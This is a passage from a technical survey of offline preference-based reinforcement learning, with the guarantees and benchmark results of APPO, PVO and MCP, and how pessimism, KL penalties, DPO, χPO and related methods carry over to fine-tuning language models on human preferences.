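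$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r,P}\ J(\pi;r,P)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]+\lambda_1\mathcal{E}_1(r)+\lambda_2\mathcal{E}_2(P).$$

The term $\mathcal{E}_1$ is APPO's penalty, averaged over the log. The term $\mathcal{E}_2$ sums the absolute differences between the probabilities that $P_h$ and $\widehat P_h$ assign to each logged next state. In each round, MCP finds the reward $r^t$ and dynamics $P^t$ that minimise this objective for the current policy. It then computes the expected reward after each action in that pessimistic model and raises the probability of the better actions, using the same multiplicative rule as APPO. The output is again a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds.

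The theorem assumes realizable reward and transition classes. For a comparison policy $\pi$, the suboptimality is, with high probability, at most of order

$$r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}
+\kappa\,r_{\max}C_R(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{N}}
+r_{\max}\big(C_P(\pi)+M_P\big)H\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of logged pairs, all of them labeled, and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}$ are bracketing numbers at precision $1/N$. The coefficients $C_R$ and $C_P$ measure coverage of the comparison policy. The rate is $1/\epsilon^2$ as long as $M_P$ stays bounded.

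$M_P$ is a serious weakness. It is the largest ratio, over all rounds, between the error of $P^t$ on the states and actions that the algorithm's own policy $\pi^t$ reaches and its error on the logged ones. If one of these policies reaches states or actions that the log doesn't cover, $M_P$ can be infinite even if the log covers the comparison policy perfectly. The theorem also sets the weight $\lambda_2$ in proportion to $\sqrt{C_P M_P}$, which nobody can do in advance because $M_P$ depends on the policies the run visits, and these depend on $\lambda_2$. $M_P$ remains in the bound even when the comparison policy is the one that produced the log.

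Wang and Zhou refine the coverage coefficients for factored dynamics and for dynamics that are linear in known features with Gaussian noise, but their bounds still contain a version of $M_P$.

The printed algorithm also fails to achieve the theorem's full guarantee, which covers rewards over whole trajectories and history-dependent comparison policies, because its update computes action probabilities from the current state alone. Suppose a sign at the start of the drive shows which of two exits the passenger wants, and the reward is 1 for taking that exit. By the time the car reaches the exits, the sign is no longer part of the state. A policy that remembers the sign always earns 1, while MCP's mixture earns 1/2 on average, however large the log. The theorem therefore needs rewards that are sums over steps, or a state that includes the history.

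The transition penalty may also be too weak. Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely next states. A model that always sends the car to a state outside those 100 is completely wrong, with a total variation distance of 1 from the truth. But the probability it gives each logged next state is off by only 0.01, so the penalty is almost zero. The planner could then treat a well-tested action as terrible. A penalty based on total variation would prevent this, but it is harder to compute.

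### The claims to be first and tractable

Kang and Oh describe APPO as the first offline preference-based algorithm that is both statistically and computationally efficient. That claim holds only for general function classes, because Zhu and colleagues had already given a closed-form pessimistic score for linear rewards, and Wang and Zhou list that earlier method as tractable.

Wang and Zhou call MCP the first tractable algorithm with a guarantee under partial coverage and unknown dynamics. But APPO's main algorithm also estimates the dynamics from the log, and its theorem requires coverage of only the optimal policy. Wang and Zhou treat APPO as concurrent work and object that it requires a realizable value class. MCP avoids that assumption but adds $M_P$, which APPO doesn't have. They also contrast MCP's $1/\epsilon^2$ rate with APPO's $1/\epsilon^4$, but the larger rate applies only to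 APPO's unlabelled trajectories. Both algorithms need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ human judgements.

These papers all use "tractable" to mean that a standard optimiser can be run on the objective. None proves that, with neural networks, the optimiser finds the solution its theorem assumes. With a finite number of states and actions, APPO's inner step is a linear program, but PVO's loss still isn't convex, because it squares a difference that contains a maximum over actions. MCP's inner step isn't convex either, because the expected reward contains products of the unknown transition probabilities of successive steps.

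The table compares the versions for unknown dynamics. Benchmark scores come from the versions in its last row.

| | FREEHAND | APPO | PVO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must represent | Reward, dynamics | Reward, dynamics, value of every policy under every candidate reward | Reward, dynamics, optimal value function | Reward, dynamics |
| Coverage | Target policy | Optimal policy, over whole trajectories | Every greedy policy of the value class | Comparison policy, plus dynamics wherever the algorithm's own policies go |
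| Pairs needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ labelled, $\epsilon^{-4}$ unlabelled | $\epsilon^{-2}$ labelled, $\epsilon^{-2}$ unlabelled | $\epsilon^{-2}$ labelled, if $M_P$ is bounded |
| Step the proof takes for granted | Exact max-min over policies and both confidence sets | Exact minimisation over value functions in every round | One exact minimisation of the value alignment loss | Exact joint minimisation over rewards and dynamics in every round |
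| Departure in practice | Penalty and alternating gradient steps, proposed without a theorem | Segments, logged next states, fixed penalty weight | Segments, logged next states, weighted imitation instead of the greedy policy | Penalty weights that differ between tasks instead of following from coverage |

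## How well do the methods work in experiments?

The benchmark scores of APPO, PVO and MCP come from simplified versions of these methods, which compare short segments instead of whole episodes. All three ran on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers or pulls levers. The score is the success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

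### The logs and the scripted rater

Choi, Jung and colleagues collected the main logs, which cover eight tasks, for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They are called medium-replay logs because they contain the training history of agents that succeeded about half the time. Kang and Oh's PVO paper lists between 300,000 and 2.4 million recorded steps per task, while their earlier APPO paper lists exactly a third as many for each task. The PVO paper reports the same scores for APPO as the APPO paper does, so if the sizes really differ, the two algorithms learned from different amounts of data.

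A script, not a person, labelled the comparisons. It drew random pairs of 25-step segments and preferred the one with the higher total true reward. In the APPO and MCP experiments, it declared a tie if the totals differed by no more than 12.5, an average of half a point per step. Each learner received 500 or 1,000 comparisons. Wang and Zhou describe the labels as real human feedback in their introduction, but state in their appendix that the labels come from the true reward.

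### Scores on Meta-World

The table shows each method's success rate, averaged over the eight tasks and both numbers of comparisons. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is a standard offline algorithm that learns values only for actions in the log. Here it uses a reward model fitted to the comparisons, except in the first row.

| Method | Average success rate, medium-replay logs |
|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | 86.1% |
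| PVO | 67.6% |
| IQL, as run for the PVO paper | 56.3% |
| APPO | 55.0% |
| MCP | 51.2% |
| IQL, as run for the APPO paper | 50.0% |
| Preference Transformer, a reward model that reads whole segments | 39.8% |
| Inverse Preference Learning, which learns values without a separate reward model | 26.9% |
| Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization, which learns a policy without a reward model | 15.5% |

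PVO has the best average, but more than 60% of its lead over IQL comes from the two button-pressing tasks. The results also vary a lot between random seeds. With 500 comparisons on the box-closing task, PVO scored 31 ± 22 and IQL 28 ± 29 over five seeds, so it is unclear which is better on that task.

The two rows for IQL show how much a baseline's score depends on its settings. IQL's advantage weight controls how strongly the policy favours logged actions with high estimated values. The APPO paper used a weight of 3. For the PVO paper, Kang and Oh tried both 3 and 10 and list 10 as the final setting. APPO beats IQL by five points in the first case and trails it by one in the second. The two papers also report different log sizes, which may contribute to the difference in IQL's scores.

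Wang and Zhou write that MCP has the best mean performance and overwhelmingly outperforms APPO on most tasks. They summarize the results by average rank, which is 2.25 for MCP and 2.81 for APPO. MCP scores higher than APPO in 11 of the 16 settings, but often by very little, and average rank doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. MCP ranks one place above APPO when it leads by 0.2 points with 500 comparisons on the button task with a wall, and only three places below when it trails by 42 points on the dial-turning task. MCP's average success rate is about four points lower than APPO's, and its scores come from three seeds instead of five.

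Results from other simulators are mixed. On DeepMind Control, where the score is the total reward of an episode, PVO scored 465 on the running cheetah with 500 comparisons, against 300 for IQL and 91 for APPO. IQL did better on the walking robot, with 927 against PVO's 792, and the two were nearly equal on the four-legged robot. Wang and Zhou also tested MCP on two simulated robots with many joints, Ant and Humanoid. As a percentage of the total reward achieved by training on the true reward, MCP reached 74% on Ant and 65% on Humanoid, compared with 65% and 59% for IQL with a learned reward. Their table gives no spread over seeds for these results.

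### Logs that mix good and bad behaviour

Good behaviour is much rarer in the medium-expert logs. For most tasks, Kang and Oh combined 50 trajectories from an expert with 50 from experts on variants of the task, 100 from experts on other tasks, 200 from a random policy, and 200 from an expert that followed its own choice only half the time. They also added noise to all actions.

PVO averaged 70.5% on these logs and IQL 62.8%, but APPO fell to 24.2%. On the sweeping task, APPO succeeded in less than 4% of attempts, while IQL succeeded in 99%. APPO is the only one of the three with an explicit penalty to protect against errors in the learned reward, and its theorem requires only that the log cover the optimal policy. The code's fixed weight on the pessimistic term is a more likely explanation for the failure than poor coverage, because the weight that the theorem requires differs between logs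 and the log contains expert trajectories.

An algorithm can also score very differently on two logs with the same mixture of sources. The APPO paper reports that IQL succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on the medium-expert log for sweeping an object into a hole, with 1,000 comparisons. In the PVO paper, IQL succeeded in 95% of attempts on a newly collected log for the same task with the same mixture. The newer log is larger and the IQL setting differs, so it is unclear what caused the gap, which is much bigger than most of the differences between algorithms that these papers report.

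### Does pessimism cause the good scores?

The most direct test would freeze the reward and dynamics at their best fit, leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged, and measure how much worse the policy becomes. Wang and Zhou's ablation tests something else. On the lever task with 1,000 comparisons, they set the weight on either the reward penalty or the transition penalty to zero. The policy made little progress in either case, and they conclude that the conservative terms are essential.

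The penalties in MCP limit pessimism by keeping the worst-case model close to the best fit. Setting a penalty's weight to zero lets the model become as unfavourable as its class allows, so this experiment shows that unlimited pessimism fails. Removing pessimism would instead require very large weights, which would hold the model at the best fit.

Their test of different weights on the transition penalty comes closer to this. The table shows the success rate for each weight, with the least pessimistic setting on the right.

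| Weight on the transition penalty | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 90.9 | 95.5 | 99.1 | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 20.8 | 23.6 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 25.7 |

Performance on both tasks is worst at one of the extreme weights, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from three seeds and the standard deviations reach 15 points. A large weight can also make gradient training harder for reasons unrelated to pessimism.

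The best weight differs between the two tasks, and MCP's scores in the main results match the best scores in this table. An offline learner can't find these weights by trying policies in the environment. With a weight of 0.03 for both tasks, MCP would score 28.3 on the sweeping task, below Inverse Preference Learning's 30.4. For APPO, Kang and Oh report that a wide range of weights works but that tuning improves performance and stability.

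IQL, PVO and MCP would avoid many unfamiliar actions even without a pessimistic reward model, which makes it harder to credit their results to that pessimism. IQL and PVO train their policies to imitate logged actions, with more weight on the better ones. MCP's code penalizes departures from logged actions, though its theorem includes no such penalty, and it evaluates policies on simulated stretches of only about two steps.

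The evidence for PVO's value alignment loss is stronger. Kang and Oh replaced the usual step-by-step loss with it in three existing algorithms, and average success rose in all three. The comparison with IQL best isolates the effect of the loss, because PVO uses the same networks and the same way of extracting a policy. Kang and Oh suggest that ordinary value learning carries a reward error at one step into the values of earlier steps, while their loss spreads the error over the whole segment.

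The benchmark tables for APPO, PVO and MCP give only final scores, so they don't show whether a low score came from a training failure or from a learned reward that overrated the policy. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* reports an example of the second problem.

### Overrating stitched behaviour

Offline learners often combine the beginning of one logged trajectory with the end of another, which is called stitching. Stitching lets them do better than any single trajectory in the log, but it is risky when the comparisons only reflect each trajectory's total reward.

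Suppose each drive has two stages. One logged drive goes through A and B, another goes through C and D, and each of these four stages is truly worth 0.5. A reward model that assigns 0.9 to A and D and 0.1 to B and C predicts all the votes correctly, because both drives total 1. If the car can switch from A to D, the model rates the stitched drive at 1.8. The planner then picks it over another logged drive that is truly worth 1.2, and loses 0.2. A pessimistic planner over the full set of plausible rewards would avoid this mistake, because a model that assigns 0.1 to A and D and 0.9 to B and C fits the votes equally well and rates the stitched drive at 0.2.

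*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization* identifies this kind of overestimation as a main weakness of methods that first fit a reward and then run an offline algorithm. It trains the policy both to imitate logged trajectories with high predicted total reward and to choose the actions with the highest learned values. Imitation keeps the policy close to whole trajectories, whose total rewards the comparisons measure better than the rewards of single steps. The paper reports higher scores than earlier methods, which is consistent with its explanation but doesn't prove that stitching was the problem.

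Methods that generate whole trajectories can also fail. Kang and Oh ran Flow to Better, which uses a generative model to produce improved trajectories and then imitates them. With 1,000 comparisons, it scored 98% on the drawer task and 63% on sweeping into a hole, where PVO scored 28%. It scored zero on the other six tasks. They suggest that it copies poor behaviour when the log has few good trajectories. Total reward still improved during training, so the failure was somewhat less severe than the zeros imply.

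OPRIDE uses far fewer comparisons, about ten, and chooses them from the log for how informative they are. A reward model fitted to so few comparisons will be wrong about much of the log, so OPRIDE also adjusts the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards, to keep the policy from exploiting those errors. If the learned reward is too high by $e$ at every step, the total overestimate is $e/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, which is $100e$ at 0.99 and $20e$ at 0.95. The drawback of a lower discount factor is that the learner gives less weight to rewards that arrive late.

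OPRIDE's reported success with so few comparisons may mean that the pairs it selects are very informative, or that the benchmark requires very little information about the reward.

### Do the benchmarks measure preference learning?

Researchers have found that the second explanation holds for many standard offline benchmarks. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown report that a trivial reward function often leads to a good policy. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports the same for rewards that are zero everywhere and even for the negative of the true reward.

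This happens when the data have the positive bias described earlier, so a learner can do well just by staying close to them. For example, an episode with a simulated walking robot usually ends when the robot falls, so long recordings tend to show good walking. A learner that avoids unfamiliar situations will also avoid falling, whatever its reward function. With such data, a preference-based method can get a high score without learning anything from the comparisons.

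A method's score should therefore be compared with the score from training on a constant reward. Suppose a method reaches 78% and training on the true reward reaches 80%. If a constant reward reaches 10%, the method has learned nearly everything that matters from the preferences, but if it reaches 77%, the preferences have contributed almost nothing.

Shin and colleagues responded by identifying existing benchmarks in which the reward matters and proposing new ones. The reward also seems to matter in the medium-replay logs from Choi and colleagues. Kang and Oh, as well as Wang and Zhou, say that random or constant rewards don't produce good policies on these logs. This makes the medium-replay scores more informative than the rest. However, none of the main result tables for APPO, PVO and MCP includes a constant-reward policy, so readers can't see how much of each score depends on the votes.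 The claim about the medium-replay logs also may not hold for the medium-expert logs or the new logs for Ant and Humanoid.

Even when the reward matters, a method's success rate is an imperfect measure of how well it learned the reward. On the dial-turning task, APPO with 500 comparisons scored 81%, while IQL trained on the true reward scored 75%. The learned reward can't contain more information than the true one, so the difference must come from the algorithm, luck, or a learned reward that happens to be easier to optimise.

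### Which predictions have the experiments tested?

The closest test of the effect of coverage is on the dial-turning task, where Kang and Oh mixed expert and random trajectories in logs of 600. With 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% random trajectories, the expert's trajectory-level coverage coefficient is at most 1, 1.3, 2 and 4, respectively. With only random trajectories, the log may not cover the expert at all. PVO, IQL and APPO all got worse as the random share rose, which agrees with the theory. But a method that imitates the log would also get worse, because it would have fewer good examples to copy.

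PVO outperformed APPO at every mixture, although its theorem requires much broader coverage than APPO's. PVO's implementation keeps the policy close to the logged actions, which probably helps it where the theorem gives no guarantee. A sharper test would keep the unlabelled log fixed and vary only which trajectories appear in the labelled pairs.

**Number of comparisons.** The theoretical error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so doubling $N$ should reduce it by 29%. Going from 500 to 1,000 comparisons reduced the average gap between PVO and IQL trained on the true reward from 20 points to 17, or by 15%. The gap for IQL with a learned reward also shrank by 15%. These figures are consistent with the theory, because the bound is only an upper limit and part of the gap comes from errors that more comparisons can't fix. On some tasks the average score fell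 with more comparisons. For example, PVO's score for sweeping into a hole dropped from 38% to 28%, although the spread over seeds was large.

None of the three studies systematically varied the size of the reward class. Preference Transformer and IQL can be roughly compared, because they use the same kind of planner but Preference Transformer has a richer reward model than IQL's per-step model. Preference Transformer averaged 39.8%, while the two versions of IQL averaged 50.0% and 56.3%. The scripted rater adds up per-step rewards, so the richer model had nothing extra to represent. The theory would predict a lower score in that case, but differences in architecture and tuning could also explain the gap.

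**Range of rewards.** The experiments provide almost no evidence about the link constant $\kappa$. In the code for all three algorithms, the reward network gives each step a value between −1 and 1, so two 25-step segments can differ by up to 50. For the sigmoid, this makes $\kappa$ about $5\times10^{21}$. PVO still learned the dial-turning task from about 100 comparisons. But the scripted rater doesn't follow the sigmoid, because it never makes a mistake when the gap is large enough. The results therefore don't test the claim that large reward gaps make human votes less informative.

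On the drawer task, Wang and Zhou simulated labeling mistakes by flipping every label with the same probability. As that probability rose, MCP's success rate fell more slowly than that of IQL with a learned reward. People, however, probably make more mistakes when comparing trajectories of similar quality, and their errors may be systematic.

Kang and Oh also tested a version of PVO that uses a learned transition model instead of the logged next states. It averaged 68.7%, compared with 69.1% for the standard code. Meta-World's physics is essentially deterministic, so the test can't measure the bias that logged next states cause when transitions are random.

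**Improvement over the reference.** FREEHAND guarantees a policy at least as good as the one that produced the log, and MCP and APPO aim for a similar result. The agents behind the medium-replay logs reached a success rate of about 50%, but MCP succeeded in only 7% to 11% of attempts at closing the box and 11% to 21% at sweeping. APPO scored 17% and 27% on the sweeping task. These scores don't necessarily mean the policies did worse than their data, because the logs also include the agents' early failures, so the log's own success rate may be well below 50%. The result tables don't list that rate. Including it for each task would show whether the learned policies improved on their data.

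## Does the theory carry over to language models?

Developers often fine-tune a language model on human preferences between two of its own answers to the same prompt, across many prompts. If they collect all the preferences before training starts, they face the offline problem. The initial state is the prompt, and each later state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each action appends a token (a word or part of a word), so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The finished answer is the trajectory.

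### What applies directly

Theorem 1 applies to language models without the extra error term for an estimated transition model, because their dynamics are known. An ordinary language model is already a history-dependent policy, because its state contains the full history. Rewards over whole trajectories also fit, since people judge finished answers. Zhan and colleagues point out that all the benchmarks in the 2022 RL4LM work score the whole text.

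The starting model is a natural reference distribution. The learner can copy it exactly, so it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference, up to sampling error.

The theory changes in one detail because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The reward can therefore be learned from the comparisons only up to a separate constant for each prompt, instead of one constant overall. Subtracting the reference's reward still cancels these constants if the reference answers the same prompts as the policy. Because nothing random happens between tokens, papers on language models usually treat a whole answer as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.

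The theory fits language models less well when some of the text comes from outside the model. If a user replies partway through or a program returns its output, the next state depends on something the learner can't simulate exactly, so the error term for the dynamics reappears.

### Long answers, wide rewards and different raters

Coverage gets much harder as answers get longer. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the starting model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the target policy picks the better word 60% of the time. The target then produces its favourite answer $1.2^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{15}$, times as often as the starting model does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a milder measure that averages this ratio over the target's answers:

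$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. In the example each position contributes a factor of 1.04, so $C^\pi$ is about 2,550. The number of comparisons in their bound is proportional to $C^\pi$. The coefficient in Theorem 1 can be far smaller for a simple reward class, but probably not for a flexible neural network.

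The range of rewards is also wide, because a language model can produce gibberish, which people would almost never prefer to a sensible answer. Huang and colleagues' error bound contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range. With a range of 5, this factor multiplies the error bound by about 22,000 and the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee by about 485 million. They call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, although the online results of Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing better pairs to compare can avoid it.

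Finally, votes from people with different tastes may not fit any single reward. Huang and colleagues also study preferences without assuming a reward, so that the winning probability for any pair of answers can take any value. The goal is a policy whose lowest win rate across all opponents is as high as possible. They prove that no algorithm can always come close to this policy, even if the log covers it well.

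For example, suppose the log compares only answers A and B, which split the votes evenly, and never includes answer C. If a single reward determines the votes, A and B must be equally good, so C would do equally well against both. Without a single reward, A might beat C 75% of the time while C always beats B, or B might beat C 75% of the time while C always beats A. The log looks identical in the two cases, but the best answer is A in the first and B in the second. Even with more votes on A and B, a learner can't tell which case holds. It can do no better than to give each answer a third of the time, and some opponent then beats it 58% of the time. An iterative version of the paper's algorithm has a guarantee, but only if the starting model covers a strong opponent for every policy.

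### Why a KL penalty isn't pessimism

The usual method fits one reward $\widehat r$ by maximum likelihood and then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\widehat r(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{\widehat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

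The KL penalty and pessimism both discourage the model from drifting, but only pessimism depends on the votes. The confidence set in FREEHAND shrinks as votes accumulate, so pessimism fades where the log is informative. The KL penalty is the same for a move towards an answer that won a hundred comparisons as for an equally large move towards one that nobody compared. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) add in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* that the penalty generally keeps the model from reaching the optimal policy, because it changes the objective.

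Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four answers. The starting model gives a safe answer, worth 1/2, half the time and a bad answer, worth 0, almost all the rest of the time. Two rare answers have probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward class contains both ways of assigning these values. In about 14% of logs neither rare answer appears, so both rewards fit the log equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one.

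With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, a KL-penalised learner with the wrong reward gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, although the starting model gave it once in 2,000 answers. It loses 0.48 compared with always giving the safe answer. FREEHAND would keep both rewards in its set, and no policy has a better worst case over those rewards than always giving the safe answer. The log therefore contains enough information to avoid the loss, but the KL-penalised learner does not use it.

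This is a small instance of over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers falls. Long answers make the problem worse because the KL divergence adds up over tokens while $C^\pi$ multiplies, so a model can move far outside the log's coverage with only a small KL divergence. In the example with 200 positions, the KL divergence is only 4.0 when $C^\pi$ is 2,550.

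### Chi-squared preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not train a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the learner can substitute this expression for the reward in the likelihood and train the language model directly on the votes. DPO is still a maximum likelihood fit with a KL penalty, so it has the weakness described above.

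Huang and colleagues change one function in DPO. Writing $z_+$ and $z_-$ for the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the preferred and the rejected answer, both methods maximise

$$\sum_{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_+)-\beta\,\phi(z_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. DPO uses $\phi(z)=\log z$. Their method, χPO, uses $\phi(z)=z+\log z$ and clips the difference to at most $2R_{\max}$ in size. With $\beta=0.05$, an answer that the model has made 148 times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.25 under DPO and 7.7 under χPO. A modest preference therefore moves the model much less under χPO.

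The extra $z$ corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is $D=(C^\pi-1)/2$. If the fitted reward has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on logged pairs, it can overstate how much a policy improves on the starting model by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D}$. Subtracting the penalty $\beta D$ limits the overstatement to about $\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy has moved. A KL penalty can't guarantee such a bound, because $D$ can grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

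For any target policy, with $\beta$ tuned to it, the loss is with high probability at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards and $\Pi$ is the class of models. Only the target needs coverage, and the class can be general as long as it contains the best policy under the combined penalty. If $\beta$ is instead proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound holds for all targets at once but grows with $C^{\pi_{\text{tar}}}$ rather than its square root.

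For the four-answer problem with $n=1{,}000$, the table shows how much each method loses compared with always giving the safe answer when the learner has picked the wrong reward.

| $\beta$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

χPO loses more when $\beta$ is large, because it stays too close to the starting model and keeps giving the bad answer. But its smallest loss is about a tenth of DPO's. A well-chosen $\beta$ still makes DPO tolerable in this problem, and Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that sometimes no $\beta$ does.

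They fine-tuned Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
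| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

At the standard setting for DPO, in the first row, the two methods perform indistinguishably. χPO degrades much less than DPO under long training or a weak penalty. Part of this advantage comes from χPO's stronger penalty at the same $\beta$, since the χPO models stayed closer to the starting model. Testing larger values of $\beta$ would show whether DPO can match χPO.

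### An adversarial reward that turns into imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a problem much closer to FREEHAND:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\ \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the votes, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline such as the distribution of preferred answers in the log. Apart from the KL term, this is the penalised problem for which Zhan and colleagues gave no theorem. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, the loss against a target policy is with high probability at most

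$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_r^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N},$$

where $R$ is the reward range, $C_r$ is the coverage coefficient of Theorem 1 and $\iota$ is the square root of the log of the class size over $\delta$. The bound is loose. With a range of 1, a coefficient of 1 and $\iota=10$, it is still about 0.7 for 60,000 comparisons, even without the KL term.

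Liu and colleagues make this trainable by swapping the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy has the closed form given above. Substituting it turns the pessimistic term into $-\beta\log\pi(a)$, averaged over the baseline's answers, plus a constant. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), therefore minimises the DPO loss plus a small weight times this imitation loss.

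The paper illustrates the benefit of the imitation term with three possible answers and a single recorded comparison, in which the first answer was preferred to the second. DPO's loss is smallest whenever the second answer has probability zero, so DPO may give the third answer, which is the worst, half the time. The imitation term moves the third answer's probability back to the first. Changing DPO's $\beta$ wouldn't help, because $\beta$ mainly changes the size of the training step, not its direction.

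The swap requires a condition close to convexity of the reward class, which linear rewards satisfy and neural networks generally don't. In the four-answer problem, if the learner chooses a policy before the reward is chosen, the safe answer guarantees 1/2. If the reward is chosen first, the policy can choose the rare answer worth 1 under that reward. Adding the average of the two rewards to the class would remove this gap, because no answer is worth more than 1/2 under that average. Huang and colleagues prove that the combination of DPO and imitation loses its guarantee without convexity.

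Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. The sampling error is about 4 points, so neither result alone clearly shows that RPO is better. RPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on two chat benchmarks. On MT-Bench, for example, the Mistral model scored 7.38 out of 10 with RPO and 7.28 with DPO.

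### Self-play against a pessimistic critic

SPAC, the algorithm of Ji and colleagues, keeps the game between policy and critic and solves it in rounds, much as APPO does. In each round, the critic finds the reward function that minimises the current policy's lead in reward over the starting model plus $\lambda$ times the average negative log-likelihood of the votes. The policy then raises the probability of answers that the critic rates highly. As in DPO, the change in the model's probabilities can replace a separate critic, so a single language model serves as both policy and critic.

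In practice, each round samples one new answer per prompt from the current model. Training fits the votes while lowering the probability of the new answers relative to the logged ones. SPAC reduces to DPO when $\lambda$ is very large and there is only one round. When $\lambda=0$, it imitates the logged answers without using the votes.

The loss against the optimal policy is with high probability at most of order

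$$(\mathfrak{C}\kappa+R)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\sqrt{\frac{c_{\mathrm{KL}}}{T}},$$

where $\mathfrak{C}$ measures the log's coverage of the optimal policy, $\kappa$ is the link constant, $T$ is the number of rounds and $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the initial one. The theorem needs coverage of only the optimal policy. But the policy after many rounds combines many critics, so for neural networks the class $\Pi$ may have to grow with $T$, which would raise the number of comparisons needed.

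The experiment is far from the theorem's conditions. With $c_{\mathrm{KL}}=4$, the last term takes about 400 rounds to fall to a tenth of $R$, but the experiment used three. The theorem also sets $\lambda$ in proportion to $\sqrt n$, which made training numerically unstable, so the code changes the critic's term and uses $\lambda=1$.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 60,000 comparisons that GPT-4 labelled. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 60.1 to 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO. They used one random seed, and the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether people prefer the answers, so the gain is weak evidence about the reward that the theorem bounds.

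### A successor from 2026 and the question of scale

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply pessimism to a DPO model after training. They multiply each answer's probability by $e^{-u/\beta}$, where $u$ bounds the error in its estimated reward, then normalize. The bound comes from a graph that links answers people have compared, and it is larger for answers with few or weak links to the rest. Because the method treats each answer separately, it does not allow the general reward classes that the methods above do. The theorem also needs a connected graph for each prompt, which a dataset with one compared pair per prompt rarely provides.

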